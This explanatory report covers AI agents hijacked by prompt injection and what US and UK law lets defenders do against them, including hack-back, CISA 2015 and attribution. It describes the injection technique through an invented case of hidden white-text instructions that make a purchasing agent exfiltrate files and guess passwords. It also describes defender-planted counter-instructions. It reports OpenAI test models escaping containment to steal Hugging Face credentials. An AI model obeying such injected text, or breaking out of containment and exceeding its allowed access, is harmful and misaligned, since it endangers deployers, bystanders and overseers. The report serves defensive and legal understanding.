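# When defenders may act against attackers who hijack AI agents

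## How attackers take over AI agents and who can respond

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and accounts that let it take actions as well as write text. For example, a chatbot can draft a reply to a supplier, while an agent can also open the mailbox, find the supplier's message, check the order against a database and send the reply. To do this, it needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that computer systems check before granting access. The deployer is the person or firm that puts the agent to work and gives it this access. The model provider is the company that runs the underlying model and sells access to it.

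Some attackers take over other people's AI agents, some steal the credentials those agents hold, and some use their own agents to break into systems. The people under attack, and the companies that supply them with AI models and online services, can respond with counter-measures, meaning any step against an ongoing attack or its source. These range from canceling a password to breaking into the attacker's own machines, and the law treats them very differently. A badly aimed counter-measure can hit a bystander, meaning someone who took no part in the attack, such as the owner of a hijacked agent.

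### Why text can redirect an agent

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text where an AI agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. Khanna explains in *Ignore Prior Instructions* (Cornell Policy Review, 2026) that the text can be in a web page the agent is browsing, a PDF it is summarizing or an email in an inbox it is tidying. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or its deployer's network.

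In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traced the weakness to the way language models handle text. The article was for security engineers who saw prompt injection as a new form of an old problem. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this because a database engine processes commands and data differently, and a properly built query ensures that it treats whatever the visitor types as data. A language model doesn't have this separation. It receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts the next one. For example, a recruiter's system might send a model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV, in which the applicant has hidden a line telling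 the model to approve him for interview. The model receives both instructions as the same kind of text and may act on either.

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its high privileges on behalf of someone who has few. They can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully repair it. Filters for known phrases fail because an attacker can keep rewording the attack. Training a model to rank its instructions above anything in the data, or marking off the data with tags, makes a successful injection less likely but still possible. Deployers have more control over the damage. At worst, an injection can do as much harm as giving the attacker the agent's tools directly, so David C favors hard limits outside the model. David C also passes on a rule of thumb, from an exchange between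 Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it is processing. This rule most restricts some of the most useful agents, which read a stranger's message and then spend money or change records because of it.

OpenAI conceded the same month that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'", in a passage that Khanna quotes. Later events support this view. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that in July 2026 four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all through the same flaw. By August criminals were developing injection tools to use against agents, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Deployers therefore have to plan what to do after a hijacking as well as try to prevent one.

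### Four ways an agent becomes part of an attack

What a defender can usefully do depends on who owns the agent and on whether anyone is steering it.

A hijacked agent serves an attacker against the wishes of the firm it works for. Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, used an agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Any GitHub user could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that instructions in a report's title could make the agent run an attacker's code. That code could plant files in a store that the nightly release process also used, and the release process had access to the credentials for publishing Cline's software. On February 17, 2026, someone used one of those credentials to publish an altered version, which installed a second, harmless program on users' machines and remained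 the current version for about eight hours. Cline describes the injection as something an attacker could do, while the entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, says an unknown actor "reportedly" did it.

Attackers who steal an agent's credentials can use them without taking control of the agent. Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, which customers of the software company Salesloft link to their records at Salesforce, a large host of customer databases. Larsen, Lin and colleagues found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that, for at least ten days in August 2025, a group used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from firms' Salesforce accounts, then searched that data for more passwords and keys. Larsen, an analyst at Google, said over 700 organizations were potentially affected, CyberScoop reported. Correcting the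 chat agent's behavior would not have stopped the theft, because the attackers used the tokens directly.

Attackers also run their own agents, using accounts and machines that they own, rent or have stolen. In late October and early November 2026, one such agent spent two weeks probing Perplexity, an AI company, for cloud credentials, at one point sending about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It used more than 40 throwaway accounts, so that no single account showed the whole campaign, and roughly 290 proxies, which are relay machines that hide the source of traffic. It failed at Perplexity, but related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). The agent was looking for credentials that could call two of the newest AI models through Amazon's cloud. With those,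 its operator could have run further attacks from someone else's account, making them appear to come from the account's owner.

The share of this work that needs a person is changing quickly. On November 16, 2026, Google described what its analysts believe is the first attack with no human involved at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers' system compared widely used software before and after each security fix, inferred the flaw, then wrote and ran code to exploit it.

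Finally, an agent can attack without anyone intending it to. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in what the company called "unintended" actions.

In each case, the affected firm sees similar requests from accounts it does not know. It has to choose a response before it knows whether they come from a criminal, a careless company or another victim.

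### The purchasing agent: an invented case

A manufacturer deploys an agent to handle its purchasing. The agent uses a model owned by a model provider and runs on a machine the manufacturer rents from a cloud host. The agent has credentials for the purchasing mailbox, the supplier database and the ordering system. It can also browse the web and run small programs, because it sometimes needs to do both to compare prices.

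An email arrives that looks like a price quotation. Its attachment contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for the agent to copy the supplier file to a web address and then look for a way into the systems of a second firm, a parts distributor. The agent copies out contracts, prices and bank details. It uses its own valid credentials, so the database logs an ordinary, authorized read. An hour later, it starts guessing addresses and passwords on the distributor's website.

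So far, the attacker has only sent an email and waited at a web address, which may lead to a machine he has stolen. The manufacturer is a victim, but it looks like an attacker.

The manufacturer, as deployer, could stop the attack fastest, by switching off the agent and revoking its credentials before they expire. But nothing in its records looks wrong yet, and it may first hear of the attack from the distributor. The distributor knows that something is attacking it, but not what or why. It can block the requests, complain to whoever runs the machine they come from, or plant false data for the agent to find.

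The model provider may be able to see the text going into and out of the model, which neither firm can see. Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025, and Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* emphasizes that the company could see the hackers' activity and cut them off only because they were using its model, Claude. When attackers run an open model on their own machines, no provider can see what they are doing. In the purchasing case there is a provider, but the account it would close belongs to the manufacturer, which may have other work running on it.

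The cloud host can stop the rented machine without understanding anything about the agent. Hosts also often have contractual access to their clients' networks, which outsiders lack. *Into the Gray Zone* (2016), a report from the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security at George Washington University, gives this access as a reason to let hosts act on clients' behalf. The state can prosecute, seize machines and seek help abroad, but it cannot do this for everyone. The Center observed that government protects companies from most other dangers but lacks the resources to take the main responsibility for this one.

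The Drift thefts show how companies can divide the response. Salesloft and Salesforce together revoked every active Drift token on August 20, twelve days after the thefts began. Google later revoked the tokens of a related email application and switched off its link to Google's office software. Each company acted on a service it ran, and none had to find the thieves first.

### Active defense and hack-back

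Disputes over how far a victim may go are much older than AI agents and have mostly been about "active defense", a phrase from the US Army. General William DePuy used it in the 1970s, while analyzing the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, to describe a mobile defense that wears an attacker down from successive positions. The Pentagon's dictionary later defined it as "limited offensive action and counterattacks" to deny the enemy a contested area, and counterattacks were to stay inside that area. On land, an officer can point to the area on a map. Much of the later dispute over computers is about where the area ends when the attacker is on someone else's network.

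Companies began striking back at attackers before lawyers had settled whether they could. In 1999 Conxion, which hosted the World Trade Organization's servers, traced a flood of junk traffic to its source and sent it back. *Into the Gray Zone* describes this as perhaps the first widely known case of private active defense. Five years later, the firm Symbiot sold a product with escalating responses, from decoys and quarantine up to reflecting an attack, and advertised it as the equivalent of "an active missile defense system". By then, "active defense" was coming to mean retaliation.

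*Into the Gray Zone* tried to rescue active defense. The Center's task force, whose co-chairs included a former Director of National Intelligence and a former Secretary of Homeland Security, saw a stalemate between people who thought US law rightly barred active defense and people who wanted companies to have more aggressive tools. The task force ranked measures by risk. Sharing information and setting decoys were among the least risky. Beacons, pieces of code hidden in a file that report where a thief has taken it, ranked near the middle. Taking down networks of infected machines was among the riskiest measures, which the Center wanted companies to take only in close cooperation with government. The ranking excluded hacking back.

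Definitions of active defense differ. The SANS Institute, a security training organization, limits it to actions within a defender's own network. Hoffman (2018), in *The Future of Cyber Defense*, uses the term for everything from firewalls to retaliation so that the whole range can be debated together. He also cites a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which at least a third of the professionals claimed to have already hacked back. Claims by conference attendees are weak evidence of what companies do, but they suggest that some defenders hacked back without waiting for permission.

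Active defense is most useful as a name for countermeasures that go beyond blocking, from decoys on the defender's own network to action on other people's networks. Hack-back is a form of active defense in which a defender, without the owner's permission, enters or damages a computer he believes is the attacker's. The Center distinguishes hack-back from "rescue missions" to recover stolen files because the rescuer intends no damage, but it advises against both because a capable thief will already have made copies. However, the machine's owner cannot tell what an intruder intends, and if the attacker was only using someone else's machine, its owner is a bystander in either case.

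It is easier to establish whose computer a counter-measure touches than what its author intended. Ranked by whose computer they touch, counter-measures fall into four groups, each reaching further than the one above it.

| Whose computer | Typical counter-measures | In the purchasing-agent case |
|---|---|---|
| The defender's own | Blocking traffic, revoking credentials, setting decoys | The manufacturer revokes the agent's database token; the distributor blocks its requests |
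| A service the defender runs for others | Closing accounts, canceling customers' tokens, stopping rented machines | The model provider suspends the manufacturer's account |
| The attacker's agent, when it visits | Counter-instructions, which are prompt injections that a defender plants to stop or misdirect an attacking agent | The distributor hides a line in its login page ordering the agent to stop |
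| Machines elsewhere | Seizing servers through the courts, hack-back | Someone breaks into the server that received the supplier file |

Counter-instructions are hard to place in any such ranking because the defender changes only his own web page, but the effect occurs elsewhere. The distributor's hidden line stays on the distributor's server, but when the agent reads it, the line changes the behavior of software running on the manufacturer's rented machine with the manufacturer's credentials. A line that makes the agent stop helps the manufacturer, but one that makes it delete every file it can reach destroys the manufacturer's files without harming the attacker.

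## What computer misuse law forbids defenders to do

US law lets a firm take almost any defensive action on its own computers, but forbids nearly all action on computers that belong to others, including the attacker. The main restriction is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the chief federal law against hacking. Congress wrote it with intruders in mind, but it makes no exception for a victim who breaks into the intruder's machine in return.

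### The offenses in the CFAA

The Act is section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. A defender who violates it is most likely to break paragraph (a)(2), which covers obtaining information, or (a)(5), which covers causing damage.

Paragraph (a)(2) applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds their authorized access, and so obtains information from a "protected computer". The term covers computers at banks and government departments, as well as any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court took this to mean at least every computer that connects to the internet. A computer abroad qualifies if its use affects American commerce. The server that received the manufacturer's supplier file is therefore a protected computer, whoever rents it. If the distributor's staff break in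 and read a list of the files there, they have obtained information, even if they copy nothing and do no harm.

A first offense under (a)(2) carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or to further another crime or tort, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. A prosecutor could argue that a company protecting its trade secrets acts for commercial advantage.

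Someone exceeds authorized access when he has permission to enter a computer but uses that access to obtain or alter information that he "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". For example, a security contractor with a login for inspecting a client's mail server might use it to get into a payroll database that is closed to him.

Paragraph (a)(5)(A) applies to anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization, even if they never enter it. Any argument about whether counter-instructions are legal has to address this wording, because a hidden line on a web page is also information that makes someone else's software act. The rest of (a)(5) covers people who enter without authorization and cause damage recklessly, or cause damage and loss without meaning to. A defender who breaks into a server only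 to look around and accidentally crashes it could be guilty of the last offense.

Intentionally damaging a computer carries up to ten years in prison for a first offense if it has serious results, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year or damage to ten or more computers. Attempts carry the same penalties, so a hack-back that fails can still be a crime.

The Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. Deleting a file makes it unavailable, and flooding a server with traffic makes the whole system unavailable. The definition has no exception for data the computer's owner has stolen. Loss means a victim's reasonable costs of responding to the offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system, plus revenue lost while a service is down.

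Anyone who suffers damage or loss can also sue if the case involves one of five kinds of harm. The easiest to show is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The others are interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain federal computers. Suppose the distributor mistakes a dental practice's server for the attacker's and deletes a folder. The practice could reach $5,000 just by paying consultants to find out what happened and restore the folder. It would have two years to sue. If financial loss was the only harm, it could recover only economic damages. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, warn companies that bystanders could add ordinary tort claims to such a suit.

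Section 1030(f) exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. It doesn't mention private companies, foreign police forces or victims. Because the activity must be lawfully authorized, an agency still needs a warrant where the law requires one.

### What *Van Buren* narrowed

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a license plate in a police database for about $5,000. The man who paid him was working with the FBI. Van Buren used his own valid credentials, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

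The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Much of the argument was about the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". Prosecutors read it as covering any express limit on how or why a person may obtain information, including limits in an employer's policy. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, read it as referring only to obtaining information through a computer that the person is authorized to access. On her reading, a user either can or cannot get into a particular file, folder or database, and the user's reasons don't matter. She called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. She added that the prosecutors' reading would make it a crime for an employee to read the news on a work computer against company rules.

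This helps people who already have access, such as a researcher who uses a website's data in a way that its terms of service prohibit. A defender who breaks into an attacker's server has no such access, and Raghavan and colleagues think the ruling is unlikely to protect him. Its reasoning may even count against him, because if a corrupt motive doesn't make authorized access a crime, a good motive probably doesn't make unauthorized access lawful. The ruling also leaves the damage offenses as broad as before, because the case was about (a)(2).

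In footnote 8, the Court left open whether contracts and policies can close a gate, or only technical barriers can. The Cato Institute calls these "policy gates" and "code-based gates". The security writer Schneier (2021), in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, found the footnote confusing because he thought the ruling had answered that question. According to *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, it remains uncertain whether a cease-and-desist letter can close a gate. Amazon's suit against Perplexity, over an AI agent that shops on Amazon's site, raises a similar question.

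The uncertainty affects defenders too. A defender who finds an attacker's control panel open to the internet, with no password, might argue that access was unrestricted. That argument is much weaker if the defender uses the attacker's password, found in a captured program, because having a password is not the same as having permission from the computer's owner. The thieves who used Drift's tokens also had working credentials but no permission.

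Schneier notes that former employees who log in to their old work systems are breaking the law, because their employer has revoked their access. Revoking a credential can therefore matter legally as well as technically, since its former holder can no longer argue that they still have permission.

### Self-defense, necessity and stolen property

The CFAA has no equivalent of the rule that lets a person under physical attack use reasonable force in return, though supporters of hack-back often ask why a company may not do the same. Rosenzweig, Bucci and Inserra (2017), in *Next Steps for U.S. Cybersecurity in the Trump Administration*, quote the Justice Department's manual on computer crime, which warns victims against hacking back: "Doing so may be illegal, regardless of the motive." They want Congress to allow more active defense, but they have little doubt that, under current law, most courts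 would find a company guilty of hacking back.

Their view is a prediction, and there are arguments against it. Courts sometimes allow common-law defenses to federal crimes even where the statute doesn't mention them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which gives companies certain powers to protect their systems, preserves "otherwise applicable common law or statutory defenses", according to FindLaw's *Protection from liability*. The Senate Intelligence Committee recognized an "inherent right of self-defense" in its report on a draft of that law, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015).

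Neither passage helps a defender much. Preserving whatever defenses apply does not create a new one. The senators were writing about companies' own networks and data, and in the same discussion they described unauthorized access to another entity's systems as "offensive" and outside the bill.

Self-defense is also a poor fit for most cyberattacks. It generally requires an imminent threat and a response no greater than necessary. The distributor can block an agent that is guessing its passwords, or disconnect the server under attack, so it doesn't need to hack back. By the time the manufacturer has traced its stolen files, the theft is over, and wrecking the server that holds them looks more like retaliation. That server may also belong to a bystander. The Justice Department's manual gives this as a further reason not to hack back, since most attacks come from systems, like the manufacturer's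 purchasing agent, that attackers have taken over without the owners' knowledge.

A hospital might have a better case if an attacker were encrypting its patient records, one system after another, from a server that the hospital's technicians could crash in seconds. The hospital could plead necessity, arguing that it broke the law to prevent a greater harm. But in *United States v. Bailey* (1980), the Supreme Court held that this defense fails if the defendant had a reasonable, legal alternative, and the hospital could probably have cut its own connection to the internet. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the Court called it an open question whether federal courts can ever recognize a necessity defense that the statute doesn't provide. A jury might sympathize with the hospital, but the hospital's lawyers could not promise the technicians in advance that the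 defense would protect them.

Rosenzweig and colleagues also consider the law of maritime piracy. US Coast Guard guidance from 2009 lets a ship's master authorize non-deadly force to protect the vessel or its cargo from theft. By analogy, this supports defending one's own network but not pursuing the attacker. At sea, only a state may chase pirates, and it must stop when the pirates' ship enters the territorial waters of that ship's own country or of a third state. They conclude that the comparison gives private companies little support for acting outside their own networks.

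The common-law right to recover property fits data theft poorly. It lets an owner in fresh pursuit of a thief use reasonable force to take back his goods, but it is mainly a defense to a civil suit, and it was made for objects that only one person can hold at a time. After a thief copies a company's files, the company still has them. The Supreme Court explained in *Van Buren* that Congress needed a computer-crime law because the old theft and trespass statutes were ill suited to crimes that did not deprive owners of property in the usual sense.

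If the owner of stolen files deletes the thief's copy, the owner gets nothing back, and under the CFAA the deletion would count as damaging data on a computer the owner had no permission to enter. Bills to legalize hack-back would create the defense that advocates of hacking back try to find in existing law.

### What CISA 2015 permits

CISA 2015 does allow some self-help. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a private entity operate a "defensive measure" on its own systems to protect its rights or property, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". With written consent, it may do the same on another company's systems to protect that company.

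Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a defensive measure is almost anything that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat. A firewall would qualify, and so would an AI agent that searches its owner's network for intruders. The definition excludes any measure that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" someone else's system, or the information on it, without the owner's consent. The definition described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's report did not mention unauthorized access. Because the final law does, CISA 2015 does not authorize a company to enter an attacker's server without consent, even if it does no harm there.

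A measure outside the definition loses the special permission, but it is not automatically a crime. The CFAA and other laws apply to it as usual.

The Committee expected that defensive measures on one network could affect others. It wanted the permission to cover harm to other systems that is not substantial, even if the company foresaw or intended it. If the distributor blocks all traffic from the manufacturer's rented machine and a genuine order fails to arrive, the distributor is probably within its rights. But the definition does not specify what counts as substantial harm, and a committee's comments on a draft can guide a court but do not bind it.

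The permission also gives only limited protection from lawsuits. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over monitoring or information-sharing that follows the law's rules. The Committee wrote that this protection does not extend to defensive measures. DHS and DOJ's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance April 2024 Update* (2024) likewise notes that the law's authorization can apply where its liability protection does not. A company sued over a defensive measure can argue that the law allowed it, but it cannot count on prompt dismissal.

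In the purchasing-agent case, the distributor's staff could stop the hijacked agent on the manufacturer's rented machine with the manufacturer's written consent. The measure would have to protect the manufacturer's rights or property, as stopping the theft of its files would. Because the cloud host owns the hardware, the distributor would be wise to get its consent too.

### Lapses and extensions of CISA 2015

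CISA 2015 expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it that November and has since passed short extensions in spending bills. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that both parties support a long renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, has blocked one. He wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the law with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials.

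The House included a ten-year renewal of the CISA 2015 information-sharing protections in its annual defense bill, which passed 216 to 212, but the Senate's draft had no matching provision (The Record, *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes*). A stopgap measure then moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

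On December 8, three days before the deadline, House members introduced another stopgap bill to extend the cyber information-sharing law again and fund the government through March 19. Matishak (2026) writes in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the law has lapsed "a handful of times" in two years, but Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses.

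Ordinary defense stays legal after a lapse, because a company needs no special permission to block traffic or cancel passwords on its own systems. But the company loses the clause that overrides other laws. This matters most for monitoring and for sharing information with competitors. The federal Wiretap Act restricts the interception of communications, so a company that monitors them would have to fit within one of the Act's exceptions. Antitrust law may apply to the sharing.

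Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from joining. He also wants Congress to update the law's definitions for AI, but he believes the existing ones could cover much of what companies need. For example, the manufacturer could probably share the hidden instructions in its email as a "cyber threat indicator," because that term includes methods of defeating a security control.

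### Britain, the Budapest Convention and servers abroad

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is in some ways stricter than the CFAA. Under section 1, a person commits an offense if he makes a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to programs or data, knowing that he has no authorization. He doesn't have to obtain any information, as he would under (a)(2) of the CFAA, so a failed login can be enough. Section 3 forbids unauthorized acts done with intent to impair a computer's operation, or with recklessness about whether they will, and carries up to ten years in prison. Authorization has to come from someone entitled to control access to the computer, so the victim of a data theft cannot authorize his own entry into the thief's machine.

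The 1990 Act protects certain law enforcement powers but has no public-interest defense for private citizens. Since 2020, a group of British security companies called the CyberUp Campaign has pressed for a statutory defense for vulnerability research and threat intelligence. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defense for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they follow certain safeguards. On those terms, a researcher who reported a flaw in an attacker's server might have a defense, but a company that used the flaw to delete files would not.

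Britain, the United States and dozens of other countries are parties to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime. Each party must make it a crime to intentionally access a computer system "without right". Each must also outlaw interfering with data or seriously hindering a system's operation without justification. The treaty does not mention hack-back. Under its explanatory report, defenses such as consent, self-defense or necessity may justify such conduct, so governments have some room to decide what their own laws allow.

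One country's permission does not bind another country's courts. Suppose an engineer in Ohio breaks into a server in Frankfurt to recover the manufacturer's supplier file. The CFAA can apply because its protected computers include foreign ones. Section 202a of the German Criminal Code, which Rosenzweig and colleagues quote, can also apply. It provides up to three years in prison for a person who unlawfully gets around a protection to obtain data not intended for him. Even if Congress legalized the break-in, the German offense would remain. British law can likewise apply if either the person or the target computer is in Britain.

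Rosenzweig and colleagues argue that an American company may have more to fear from foreign prosecutors than the criminals it is pursuing do. Many hackers live in countries that will not extradite them, but the United States might well grant an extradition request from an ally such as Germany or Japan. A large company may also have offices and property abroad that a foreign government could act against. Enforcement is not certain, and they mention anecdotal reports that German companies use active defense despite the law. But a defender may not know which country's law it is breaking, since an attacker can rent servers in several countries and move between them quickly.

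### Applying the rules to common steps

Raghavan and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a company's actions inside its own network are generally lawful, and that legal risk begins when it reaches outside. In their example, criminals try to trick a company's finance chief into sending them money. The company's technicians set up a convincing website, ask the criminals to log in and enter their bank details, and record the traffic the criminals send. This is lawful because the criminals come to the company's server. If the site also installed software that took screenshots on the criminals' computer, the company could violate the CFAA, the Wiretap Act and state wiretap laws.

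Beacons are harder to classify because the thief carries them across that boundary himself. Raghavan and colleagues think a beacon could violate the CFAA if it keeps reporting after a thief has taken the file out of the network. Whether it does may depend largely on how the beacon works. A document that loads an image from the company's website when someone opens it reveals roughly what any website visit does, such as an internet address and the time. A program that searches the thief's disk is much closer to an ordinary intrusion.

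The same boundary applies when a company leaves its defense to an AI agent. In another example, an agent testing a company's network finds a device that an attacker has taken over. If the agent follows the attacker's connection to a third party's computer and takes countermeasures there, the company could face claims of unauthorized access. The CFAA requires intent, which might help a company whose agent ignored a clear limit, but would help less if the company gave the agent attack tools and set no limit.

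The table assumes that a private company acts without a court order or government authority.

| Step | US law | UK law | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging traffic on its own systems | Generally lawful; CISA 2015 expressly permits monitoring while it is in force | Generally lawful, subject to privacy and interception law | Capturing other people's private communications |
| Running a honeypot, a decoy system that invites attack, on its own network | Generally lawful | Generally lawful | Installing code on the visitor's computer |
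| Using a beacon that reports from a stolen file | Uncertain; possible CFAA and Wiretap Act violations | Uncertain; possible section 1 offense | How much the beacon collects, and whether it runs code on the thief's computer |
| Deleting stolen data remotely | Crime under (a)(5), and under (a)(2) if the company also obtains information | Crime under sections 1 and 3 | Consent from the computer's owner |
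| Flooding a server with traffic | Crime under (a)(5)(A), even if the company never enters the server | Crime under section 3 | Consent from the owners of the server and of any network affected |

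## Finding out who controls an attacking agent

Attribution means establishing which machine, person or organization is behind an attack. For an attack by an AI agent, this can require finding out five things: which machine sends the traffic, whose account it runs under, which model the agent uses, who gives the instructions, and whether that person works for a state. An investigator can get one of these right and the next wrong, for example by tracing an attack to the correct server and then wrongly blaming the company that rents it.

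### Who holds the evidence

| Finding | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Internet addresses, times of requests, names of other computers in the traffic | The victim, then proxy operators and cloud hosts |
| The account | Sign-up details, payments, login history | Cloud hosts and other online services |
| The model | Inputs and outputs that match the attack in time and content | The model provider, or only the attacker if he runs an open model himself |
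| The person | Instructions to the agent, payments, seized devices, slips that connect two identities | The model provider, the deployer, the police |
| The state | Intercepted messages, informants, links to earlier campaigns | Intelligence agencies and some large security companies |

Without help, a victim can usually trace an attacking agent only to an internet address. That address may belong to a proxy, like those the agent probing Perplexity used, and the proxy's operator may keep no records. If it belongs to a cloud host, the host knows which customer rented the machine but will rarely tell a stranger. In the United States, the victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for a subpoena, which often takes weeks. A subpoena can produce names and payment records, but generally not the contents of a customer's communications, because the Stored Communications Act bars the providers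 it covers from giving these to private parties without consent. How far the Act covers an agent's exchanges with a model is unsettled.

An agent's behavior alone is a poor guide to which model it uses. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events after agents broke into its systems that July, and still did not know which model they used. Knowing the model would not have revealed the attacker's nationality either, because anyone can download an open model. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, for its own analysis.

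Investigators have traditionally identified hackers by their habits and mistakes, such as their working hours, the language of their notes or a nickname they reused on a forum. Agents leave fewer of these traces. The law firm Shumaker's advisory *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes the Hacker* cites Anthropic's finding that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the Chinese espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025, while people stepped in at a few decision points.

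It is even harder for a company to get evidence of a state's role. In international law, a state is responsible for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A hacker's location or choice of model doesn't prove either. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, predicts that the July attack would have caused an international crisis if it had come from a Chinese company's model. A government that blamed Beijing would have been wrong, because the attack grew out of a company's test and nobody had ordered it.

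### The purchasing agent, from the distributor's side

The parts distributor's technicians see someone guessing passwords on their website, always from the same internet address. A public registry shows that the address belongs to a cloud host. The technicians can block the address within minutes, without knowing who is behind it. They also send the host a complaint with the address, the times and a sample of the requests. The host matches these to the machine that the manufacturer rents and forwards the complaint to the manufacturer, but does not tell the distributor who its customer is.

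Suppose the distributor learns the manufacturer's name anyway, because the agent includes it in its requests. The evidence shows only that a machine rented by the manufacturer is guessing passwords, though the distributor may suspect that the manufacturer is after its prices. The distributor's logs would look the same whether an employee ordered the guessing, a thief had the manufacturer's login for the cloud host, the agent misread its task, or an outsider hijacked it.

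The manufacturer and the model provider have the records that could settle this. The manufacturer's log shows that its agent opened the false quotation about an hour before the guessing began. The provider may still have the hidden instructions, which entered the model with the rest of the attachment. Losey (2026), in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, warns security teams that they will have to preserve, understand and defend such records. The distributor should ask both companies at once to preserve them, before they are routinely deleted. The manufacturer has good reason to help, since the log supports its innocence, and it can consent to the provider releasing its records.

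Clearing the manufacturer does not identify the attacker. He may have sent the email from a stolen mailbox, and the server that received the supplier file may belong to another victim. Police would probably need help from several companies, perhaps in several countries, so identifying him could take much longer than the password guessing, which may have lasted twenty minutes.

The distributor therefore has to act on partial findings, and it should require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Blocking the wrong address does little damage, and the technicians can reverse it. Before publicly accusing the manufacturer, the distributor would need evidence of who was steering the agent. A company that automates its response may act without that evidence. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports Mickens's warning about agent-run firewalls that would trace an intrusion to London or Berlin and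 then do "something offensive". In the purchasing case, such a firewall would attack the manufacturer.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the source

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The agents escaped, and between July 11 and 13 they took credentials from Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code.

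Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses a language model to pick out serious alerts, detected the intrusion. The company saw thousands of actions coming from a changing set of short-lived computing environments. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. It first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The company then used GLM-5.2 because it could run that model on its own machines. When it announced the attack on July 16, it did not know who was responsible.

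The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outsider's account on another service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. It told OpenAI that the same outside account, and the name of an OpenAI server, had appeared in its own investigation. On July 21, OpenAI publicly accepted that its models were responsible.

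The server's name by itself would have been weak evidence, because a thief could have broken into OpenAI as well. The credentials were much stronger evidence, since OpenAI's agents had stored the same ones that Hugging Face's attacker had taken, which neither company could have discovered alone.

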